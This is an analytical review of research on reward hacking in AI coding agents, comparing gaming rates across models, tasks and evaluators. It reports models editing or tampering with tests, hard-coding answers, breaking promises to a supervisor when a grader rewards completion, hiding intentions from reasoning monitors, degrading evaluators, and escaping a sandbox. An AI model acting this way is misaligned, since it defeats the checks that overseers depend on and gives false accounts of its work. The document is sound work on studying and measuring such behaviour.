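METR caught models cheating in 2025 even though the models could identify cheating as something users didn't want. This result supports the first premise but shows that it isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps among stronger models, which is consistent with the argument but may reflect greater skill instead.

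### How o3's behaviour changed during training

The experiment on OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier, from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), provides the most direct evidence on the third premise. A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended objective as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers needed a way to tell them apart. Stating a conflict between the two goals in the prompt was unreliable, because models can recognise it as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

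They instead changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave. If each copy tends to write in the style it attributes to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of users'. Each copy was taught both preferences because a model that knew only the grader's might assume that users share it and follow it for their sake.

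Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved checkpoints from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over training when two of these other authorities disagreed with each other, so the shift toward the grader is less likely to be only a result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better.

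Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

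The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. It hadn't simply become less honest, because it kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a categorical failure. It then reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests didn't pass, and broke the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

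The results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some evaluations. The method compares the grader's influence with that of other authorities, so it doesn't measure λ directly. It also can't show that capability itself lowers internalisation, because the model became more capable through the same training that rewarded it for satisfying graders.

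That training is the more likely cause. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. After this training, the shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Each comparison used the same model before and after training, so model size can't explain the increase.

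### Training for internalisation

Training may be able to raise internalisation as well as lower it. Højmark and colleagues obtained some evidence of this while checking their method. They instructed copies of gpt-oss-120b to act for users, OpenAI's leadership or the grader, and kept the runs in which the model did what its assigned authority preferred. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the authority were its own goal, and trained on the result. The copy trained to please leadership sided with leadership on all four coding evaluations. The copy trained to please users moved towards users, but still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so little training taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

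Developers can also try to stop training from eroding internalisation. Rogero describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, worked better. An exploit then no longer goes against their instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to disregard them. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and others have found gaps in it.

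Training for internalisation is also difficult because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the principal's aims, so training may teach the model more about the grader without changing the model's priorities. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier alignment training that carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own o3 results come from checkpoints without safety training, so it remains open whether such training would have reversed the trend.

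## When tasks and evaluators change with capability

The models in earlier sections compare weaker and stronger systems using the same task and score. In practice, people give more capable systems larger tasks and also use those systems to write tests and review work. Coverage, the share K/N of intended requirements that the score measures, can therefore rise or fall as capability grows.

### The growth condition for coverage

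Coverage rises only if K grows by a larger percentage than N. Suppose a database has four features, and each feature and each pair of features counts as one requirement, for a total of 10. The SQL tests measure 4 of them. A more capable agent can build a database with eight features, which has 36 requirements by the same count. If the principal doubles the number of measured requirements to 8, coverage still falls from 40% to 22%, because the total has more than tripled.

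In their Proposition 2, Wang and Huang generalise this to agents that combine tools, such as a web browser and a database client. They assume that T tools create at least

N = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

requirements. Each tool adds one requirement of its own, T(T − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, and α is the share of pairs whose interaction matters. Each measured requirement costs at least a fixed amount c to check. If the budget for checks grows more slowly than the square of T, the requirements outgrow the checks and coverage tends to zero.

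The table shows the results for α = 0.1 and one check per tool. The last three columns show the relative shortfall in the square-root model used earlier for omitted requirements, where λ is the weight the agent gives to the score.

| Tools | Requirements, at least | Coverage, at most | Shortfall, λ = 0.5, fixed score weight per requirement | Shortfall, λ = 0.5, fixed total score weight | Shortfall, λ = 1 |
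|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 69% | 4% | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 595 | 17% | 5% | 33% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 2% | 1% | 73% | 86% |

Wang and Huang also claim that the loss will eventually exceed that of any system with a given higher coverage. As explained earlier, however, lower coverage doesn't always mean a larger loss. In the first shortfall column, the loss is smallest at the lowest coverage.

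The assumption that α stays fixed as tools are added is also open to question. If α is 0.1, the average tool interacts with about one other when there are 10 tools, and with about 100 others when there are 1,000. Engineers try to prevent this by dividing systems into modules that interact with only a few others. If each tool interacts with four others regardless of the total, the system has three requirements per tool, and one check per tool keeps coverage at 33%. Wang and Huang rule out α = 0 because combining tools that never interact would bring no benefit, but that argument doesn't rule out an α that shrinks as tools are added.

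They also assume that each interaction needs its own check, but one SQL query that selects, joins, groups and filters exercises all six pairs of those features. With 81 tools, 90 test runs of nine tools each can cover all 3,240 pairs, with each pair in exactly one run, so barely more runs are needed than there are tools. A run may still miss a faulty interaction if the final result looks right, and a failed run doesn't show which of its 36 pairs is at fault.

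The assumption that the cost per check, c, is fixed matters most if AI systems write the checks. Keeping coverage at 69% with 100 tools would take about 410 checks. The budget that once paid for 100 checks would cover them if the cost per check fell by about three-quarters. Wang and Huang consider it unsustainable for the budget to grow with the square of T, but cheaper checks could make that growth unnecessary.

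*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a version of their theory. It multiplies an estimate of distortion by a factor that grows with the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so any estimate above about 0.15 reaches the cap. The factor is a rule of thumb derived from the theory, so it isn't evidence for the theory.

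### The case that checking falls behind

The Qwen Team at Alibaba argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that, contrary to the usual assumption, checking solutions has become harder than producing them. Coding agents now generate complex programs easily, but every test or judge only approximates what the principal wants, and training teaches the agent to exploit the difference. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the evaluator.

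An evaluator should be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to the principal's intent and hard to exploit, but most existing ones seem to meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but capture little of the intent. Language-model judges are cheap and more faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit but too expensive to use at scale.

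The argument also includes Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. The theorem adds little, because it applies equally to programs written by weak and strong agents, and many individual programs can still be proved correct.

The Qwen Team trained a model to repair real software, with test results as the reward. They had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. The model still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% overall. It tampered with the testing software in 8.3% of runs, but only 41% of those passed.

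They then added a monitor that examined the commands, network accesses and edits in each run and penalised suspicious ones. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a detected shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
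| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Total pass rate | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A principal who looked only at the total pass rate would choose the model trained without the monitor, although it did less legitimate work. That model's legitimate performance collapsed late in training, even as its pass rate could still rise.

These results show that one fixed reward failed and that monitoring helped. They don't show that every fixed reward fails, since the Qwen Team compared an updated monitor with no monitor rather than with a fixed monitor. The same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the measurements, so a shortcut it didn't detect would count as legitimate work.

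Another experiment suggests that evaluators improve as the models behind them improve. An AI evaluator inspected up to four versions of a complete software project and tried to pick the one that would do best on hidden tests. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose correctly on 62.6% of tasks, its successor Qwen 3.7 Plus on 67.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 70.4%. Better instructions had raised an earlier evaluator's success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. Some evaluators had repaired the code before grading it or explained away failed tests.

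Using an evaluator to select training data also helped. A model trained on the selected examples scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random examples. But the evaluators were judged against hidden tests. Those tests capture only part of the principal's intent, as the Qwen Team itself argues, so agreeing with them doesn't show that an evaluator can detect what they miss.

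To show that checking lags, researchers would have to compare progress in solving problems with progress in checking solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did part of this with 14 open models and GPT-4o on problems with definite answers. The same verifier caught fewer errors when they came from a stronger model. Harder problems probably don't explain this, because difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers caught errors. Models that solved more problems generally verified better too, but the benefit levelled off on easy problems and appeared on hard ones only above a minimum level of skill. These models are now old, and the study provides little evidence about open-ended software projects.

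*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as computing power and data grow, automating work becomes much cheaper, and agents can do more work than people can afford to verify. Its prediction that this gap will widen depends on verification costs falling more slowly than automation costs.

### Models that improve the tests

The strongest evidence that language models can help improve evaluators comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used them to find weaknesses in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. A model first writes tests for the code that a known correct repair affects. It then writes plausible but faulty repairs that pass the original tests, and adds tests to reject any that also pass the new ones. It also loosens tests that reject correct alternative repairs. A system needs the same skill of finding wrong answers that pass in order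 to game tests, but here that skill helps the principal.

In one task, the repair had to convert passwords to text before handing them to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 faulty repairs passed. Those repairs failed a new test that used passwords that were not text.

The method strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that passed the old tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. An earlier method that also used language models had strengthened the tests for only 2% of the tasks, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure the effect of a better model.

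Yu and colleagues could always compare against a known correct repair, but a principal who commissions new software has no such reference. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that test suites written by five language models caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the correct behaviour. A triggering input reveals a fault only if the test also states the correct output, and working that out can be as hard as the task itself. *ProgramBench* (2026) found that generated tests execute about as much of a program's code as developers' own tests, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence that the generated tests catch errors.

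Checking can also improve without a more capable model. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into coding agents. Instructions and reminders to verify the work brought modest gains without making the models produce more text, and the results also supported adding an independent reviewer. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a model with fixed weights built up useful checking skills from feedback on its failures. It therefore seems doubtful that each check takes a fixed amount of effort, although none of these experiments measures how that effort changes as the number of interactions grows.

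### Requirements and conditions nobody wrote down

Better tests of the written requirements can raise coverage only to the share of requirements that are written down. If the specification states 60% of the requirements and the tests measure half of those, coverage is 30%. Perfect tests would raise it to 60%. That would close what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, but it would not change the requirement gap, which is the difference between the written requirements and what people want.

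A requirement gap can come from an omission, an ambiguity, a conflict between requirements or a change in what people want. In one example, an optimiser had to balance work among an AI model's specialised parts, called experts. It improved its balance score by sending no work to some of them. Nobody had written a requirement that every expert should receive work.

The model gap, the difference between the assumed environment and the real one, can also grow after a program has passed every test. For example, a driver update might leave a graphics program with too little memory. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into a company's systems to look for the answers.

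Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI agents make both gaps more dangerous. Agents revise their work much faster than people, and they learn more about what the evaluator rewards from each error message or benchmark result. Additional AI reviewers can catch ordinary mistakes, but if they read the same requirements and make the same assumptions about the environment, they can all overlook the same omission.

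Both gaps can close for a strictly limited task, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Even then, the guarantee covers only the arithmetic, not the circuit's speed or power use.

For open-ended tasks, Krentsel and colleagues propose an outer loop around ordinary testing. When deployed software misbehaves, people decide whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the assumed environment or the evaluator, then revise that part and test again. This relies on human judgement, which they expect to become a bottleneck as writing software gets cheaper. They support this with examples and argument rather than measurements.

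Data from *The Verification Horizon* suggests how sparse that judgement can be. An AI judge labelled about 536,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the initial requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval, 3.5% expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. AI systems can help people notice missing requirements, but someone with authority still has to decide whether a proposed requirement is one the principal has.

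### When the evaluator and the system adapt to each other

Revising an evaluator also changes what the system learns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes this part of its *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, which attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces. First, an evaluator compresses a complex objective into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same mark. Second, optimisation pushes the system towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. Third, through what the survey calls *co-adaptation*, the system adapts as developers repair the evaluator, sometimes by finding another weakness or hiding the old exploit.

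The survey cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor that read a model's written reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only its actions. But when training also penalised the model for what the monitor found, the model could learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning and keep exploiting the tasks. The survey also describes research by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly updating a reward model reduced overoptimisation, but only with certain methods of updating it and carrying over old data.

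The Qwen Team recommends repeatedly revising the evaluator, while the survey warns that the system and evaluator may develop the same blind spots. Both can be right, because a revision helps if it adds information about the intended objective that the old evaluator lacked. The Qwen monitor added such information by examining how the model obtained its solution, whereas the tests checked only the finished code. Retraining a judge on the opinions of a similar judge may add very little information.

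As it stands, the hypothesis is hard to disprove because it can explain either outcome of a repair. A fall in gaming can be attributed to reduced compression, and gaming that moves elsewhere can be attributed to the system adapting. A testable version would have to predict which repairs will last.

### When degrading the evaluation pays

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to weaken its evaluator. They distinguish a *Goodhart regime*, in which the agent neglects unmeasured requirements but leaves the evaluation unchanged, from a *Campbell regime*, in which the agent makes its work harder to assess.

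They first assume that coverage never rises as the agent becomes more capable, because more complex work is harder to judge. This assumption doesn't require the agent to act strategically. They then let the agent spend part of its budget B on lowering coverage further. They conjecture that doing so benefits the agent only when B exceeds some threshold B*. They also conjecture that the principal may be worse off with an agent just above the threshold than with a weaker one, which they call a *capability trap*.

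An invented example shows how both could happen. There are four equally valuable qualities, and the level of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator can initially assess two of them, and the score is the average of those it can assess. The agent cares only about the score, and it can spend 50 units of effort to make one of the two impossible to assess.

| Budget B | Score if it leaves the evaluation alone | Score if it degrades the evaluation | What the agent does | Value to the principal |
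|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.3 | 5.5 | Leaves it alone | 12.6 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Either | 14.1 or 7.1 |
| 120 | 7.7 | 8.4 | Degrades it | 8.4 |
| 250 | 11.2 | 14.1 | Degrades it | 14.1 |
| 400 | 14.1 | 18.7 | Degrades it | 18.7 |

Just above the threshold of 100, the principal's value falls by half and doesn't recover until the budget reaches 250. The agent's aims are the same throughout. Wang and Huang compare this to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. Marklund and colleagues also found that a score can be useful with a limited agent and harmful with a more capable one, but in their model the agent doesn't interfere with its evaluator.

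The example depends on the score being an average. If the score were the sum of the qualities that the evaluator can assess, hiding one would only remove points, so the agent would never spend any of its budget on it. Wang and Huang's formula works like the sum, because it gives each measured quality a fixed weight. An agent that follows it can't gain by reducing coverage at any budget, so their first conjecture needs a different rule for the score. They acknowledge a narrower gap. They reason that honest work yields more at low budgets and manipulation yields more at high ones, but they haven't shown in general that the advantage switches only once.

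Another difficulty with the second conjecture is its claim that the principal's welfare always rises with capability below the threshold. The starting assumption allows coverage to fall without any manipulation. If the evaluator in the example stopped measuring one quality at a budget of 100, without being manipulated, the principal's value would drop from 14.1 to 10.

That assumption has some support from Zhou and colleagues, whose verifiers missed more of the errors made by stronger models. But a capable agent can also make its work easier to assess, for instance by writing simpler code or supplying a proof that a computer can check.

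Researchers could test the assumption by keeping an evaluator fixed, giving the agent larger budgets, and measuring how accurately the evaluator judges work of independently established quality. To find out whether any decline in accuracy is strategic, they could tell the agent in half of the runs that parts the evaluator can't assess will score zero, and in the other half that the evaluator will ignore those parts. An agent that degrades the evaluation for reward should produce more unassessable work when told it will be ignored. If the work is hard to judge only because it is complex, the instruction should make little difference. If independently measured value falls as the budget passes the point where the two halves start to differ, that would be evidence for a capability trap.

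## Gaming rates measured across models

Published measurements disagree about whether more capable models game more. Rogero, writing for the advocacy organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), calls the results mixed and reports that Cursor found more gaming among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found more gaming among more capable models, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps among stronger models. These studies use different tasks, measures of capability and definitions of gaming, so they could all be right about what they measured.

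### Gaps that may come from inability

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs on 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last of which ran several other companies' models. The researchers measured gaming as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, and capability as the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

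Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps on average, although even the strongest had some gap. But all the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, so the gap was roughly the share of hidden tests they failed. The smaller gaps therefore mean only that stronger models passed more hidden tests, which one would expect even if no model ever took a shortcut.

The hidden tests add no requirements to the written instructions, so every gap counts as gaming under the broad definition. But Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures by type and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program failed in unusual cases. Weaker models had more trouble making features work together. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set helped a lot with the SQL database but barely changed the gap on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues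 suggest that the feature combinations in those tasks were simply hard to build.

They also tested a C compiler built independently of their benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, guided by an older suite of more than 900 C programs, which the compiler passes in full. On the new benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for autonomous agents on the same task. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, an error the older suite doesn't check for.

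Zhao and colleagues treat the result as reward hacking against the older suite. But the compiler's developers never used the benchmark's visible tests, so a gap of this size can arise without anyone exploiting those tests. The measure is a good indicator of how much a test report overstates a program's quality, but a much weaker indicator of whether a model chose an exploit over honest work.

The same difficulty affects the study's result about task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract says 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Code size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

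Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the tests do. Their task list supports this. The reference programs for the long tasks are about nine times as long as those for the short tasks, but the long tasks average 54 visible tests and the short tasks 53. Test coverage therefore probably falls as tasks get longer. But longer programs are also harder to write, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

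### When honest work cannot pass

Zhong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. They took 103 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench, then changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In one version they changed a single test to expect the wrong answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicts an existing one. Models could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unedited and to stop if they found a faulty one. Passing therefore required breaking the instructions. The cheating rate is the share of tasks passed, so it counts only successful cheating. They measured capability by performance on the original benchmark.

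GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. With contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more on the repair tasks, except among the Claude models, where the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The models cheated less on the competition problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% with one wrong test.

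This design makes a rising trend more likely, because the fall in gaming predicted earlier for very capable systems can't occur if honest work always fails. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* points out that such a test shows what a model does when no honest solution exists, not whether it takes shortcuts when one does.

The design also helps explain why two studies found opposite effects of difficulty. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a repair task when the original task was easier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more hacking on harder puzzles. Making a puzzle harder lowers the chance of honest success but leaves the answer file just as easy to read. In an impossible repair task, honest work fails at every level of difficulty, but cheating on a harder task requires more understanding of the code. Both results would be expected if gaming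 depends on how hard the exploit is compared with the honest work.

Some passes on impossible tasks are more worrying than others. *EvilGenie* argues that correcting a faulty test is arguably desirable even when the instructions forbid it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, reversed a false assertion about how Python handles classes and left a comment explaining why the original could not hold. GPT-5, by contrast, dealt with a contradictory test by creating an object that counts as equal to any text. On the contradictory repair tasks, the Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, so models with similar cheating rates can behave quite differently.

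### Trends on a fixed set of problems

*EvilGenie* uses 154 hard competition problems, most of them solvable. It gives the agent a folder containing the tests and the script that runs them, and the agent can edit both. The paper compares ten models in the same agent software, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An AI judge decides whether each solution is gaming, and the paper measures capability as the share of the problems a model solves.

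The paper found no significant overall trend in gaming rates with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, gaming fell over time and as capability rose. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an unusually high rate on ordinary problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than Sonnet 3.7 on the few problems whose tests reject some correct answers.

Trends are hard to detect when gaming rates are low. In a separate experiment, *EvilGenie* tested developers' own coding agents on 145 ordinary problems. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on one problem (0.7%), and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, did so on three (2.1%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.02% to 3.8% and 0.4% to 5.9%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

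The paper's warning that gaming may have moved to harder tasks also applies to comparisons between models. Suppose a model always games 10% of the problems it can't solve. Its overall gaming rate is 6% if it can't solve 60% of all problems, but 2% if it can't solve 20%. A rough correction is to divide the number of problems each agent gamed by the number it failed to solve honestly. Codex failed to solve 33 honestly and Claude Code 84, so their rates become 3.0% and 3.6%, which removes nearly all of the apparent difference between them.

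That correction depends on what counts as gaming. Claude Code also wrote 30 "heuristic" solutions, and Codex wrote one. These work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. For example, a program might solve small cases by trying every possibility and return a fixed answer for large ones. If heuristic solutions count as gaming, the corrected rates are 39% for Claude Code and 6% for Codex. *EvilGenie* classes them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they might be a reasonable best effort.

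### Comparisons within one model family

Models from different developers differ in much more than capability, so comparisons within a family are more informative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. In this training, models earn reward for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Only OLMo 3's earlier version had already been trained in reasoning, using the written reasoning of other models.

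The study used eight settings, three of which involve coding or a command line. In a summarisation setting, the article is missing, and the model games the task if it invents a summary. In a sales setting, the agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a customer-service setting, the agent can improve its ratings by giving the rating link to friendly customers and withholding it from angry ones. The gaming rate in that setting is how much more often the agent withholds the link from angry customers than from friendly ones.

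Gaming became more common after the training in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% for the OLMo pair to 170%. A 170% increase would take a rate from 10% to 27%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training included many coding problems.

It is hard to tell how much of this increase comes from greater ability. Before the training, some models made so little progress in the more complicated settings that they couldn't have gamed them. But greater ability can't explain the whole increase. In two of the eight settings, gaming only requires choosing an answer that the prompt says will score well. The average rate rose in seven of the eight settings, so it must have risen in at least one of those two.

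Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to changing capability alone by varying how much the same model reasoned. All six models they tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with low or high effort. The overall effect is positive but weak. These settings may understate it because the researchers chose exploits that even fairly weak models could carry out, so extra reasoning could do little to help a model find one.

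More search had a clearer effect in an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix. Three models tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the program on its own, and the private score was the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks with a better public score exceeded the share with a better private score by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. This difference includes legitimate speedups that didn't carry over to the full training run, so it is clearer evidence of a growing realised gap than of growing use of exploits.

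Results on model size are less consistent. As described earlier, Beigi and colleagues found that gaming rose steeply with size in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained four Qwen2.5 models in the same size range on text versions of small grid puzzles. In some of these puzzles, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that represents what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two rewards at every model size.

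Çağatan and Zhao think this happens because even the smaller models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and then stop exploring before they find a safer one. Their result shows that training had the same kind of effect across sizes, but it does not show that larger models game more. The evidence is also thinner for the largest model, which had three repeated runs only in two puzzles where the observed and hidden rewards are identical by design. Evidence about the gap between its observed and hidden rewards therefore has to come from the other two puzzles.

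Four other models were also tested without any training, and two of the puzzles show how ability can affect the result. In one, a shortcut crosses a hazard, and a supervisor who penalises taking it is sometimes absent. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. Their hidden rewards ranged from 0.4 to 13.4, but observed reward exceeded hidden reward by 13.5 to 17.1 points for every model, so better performance didn't reduce the gap.

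In the other puzzle, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles and is supposed to follow them around a track. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48, compared with 9 and 13 for GPT-5-mini. The exploit earned less observed reward than completing laps, so a model better at maximizing that reward had no reason to use it.

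The prompts didn't state the goals of the puzzles, so some apparent gaming may have been confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had achieved without being told. Confusion can also look like good behaviour. In a puzzle about whether an agent lets people interrupt it, the Thinking model earned a high hidden reward by walking onto the interruption tile, which it had mistaken for an item to collect.

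*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also tested two models from the same family. Averaged across four types of exploit, GPT-5.4 hacked 8.5% of its runs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini hacked 10.0%. The smaller model exploited planted bugs more often (40% compared with 28%), but in two-player games the larger one was slightly more likely to read an opponent's instructions and to alter them (2.9% compared with 0% for each exploit). With only five runs per game, these differences are too small to show that model size affects hacking rates.

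### Why the trends conflict

The choice of task can matter much more than the choice of model. The table shows published rates for GPT-5 alone.

| Task | GPT-5's gaming rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems with sound tests | 0.7% | *EvilGenie* |
| Competition problems with contradictory tests, strict instructions | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| METR's research and software tasks | 2.3% | METR |
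| Competition problems with one wrong test, strict instructions | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Repair tasks with contradictory tests, with an option to stop and ask for help | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Competition problems whose tests reject some correct answers | 44% | *EvilGenie* |
| Repair tasks with contradictory tests, no such option | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Repair tasks with one wrong test | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
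| Competition problems with contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% | Zhong and colleagues |

The 44% rate is four problems out of nine. Even without it, rates for the same model range from about 1% to 92%. A trend found on one type of task may therefore not hold on another.

How researchers count gaming can also change the measured rate several-fold. In *EvilGenie*, 4.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, though a third of these were legitimate programs that ran too slowly. As a share of the submissions that passed every visible test, the figure is 8.7%. An AI judge classified 4.5% of the model's runs as gaming, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions count.

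AI judges may also miss more gaming on the larger tasks that people give to more capable systems. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as judges on runs already known to have cheated. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on competition problems, but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks, which involve many files. If the true gaming rate were 20% on both, the measured rate would be about 17% on the competition problems and between 8% and 13% on the repair tasks. The measured rate could therefore fall as tasks get larger, even if the true rate stayed the same.

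Small changes to the test conditions can reverse a ranking of models. GPT-5 cheated slightly more than Claude Opus 4.1 on contradictory repair tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that letting models skip or abandon an impossible task strongly reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect or slightly increased it in the other models.

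Prompts that forbade the specific exploit reduced gaming in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but had less effect on problems with a faulty test. In ordinary use, developers would find it hard to write prompts this precise because they don't know every exploit in advance.

Differences in how developers train their models can also create a misleading overall trend. In this invented example, each developer's newer model is more capable than its older one and games less.

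| Developer | Model | Capability score | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older | 40 | 20% |
| A | Newer | 50 | 10% |
| B | Older | 60 | 50% |
| B | Newer | 70 | 40% |

In a straight-line fit to all four models, the gaming rate rises by 10 percentage points for every 10 points of capability, but within each developer's models it falls by the same amount. The pattern is partly similar in the study by Zhong and colleagues, where gaming rose with capability overall but fell among the newer Claude models. The trend across all models may therefore reflect differences between developers more than the effect of capability.

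A model's tendency to game varies across studies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for gaming in *EvilGenie* and cheated more than newer Claude models on the impossible tasks. But it was one of the two models that gamed least across Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings. Most of those settings don't involve coding, so its cheating on tests may not extend to other work.

The earlier study by Zhao and colleagues measured gaming rates as the share of optimisations that improved the public score but not the private one. The ranking of three models by this rate reversed completely between two types of programming task.

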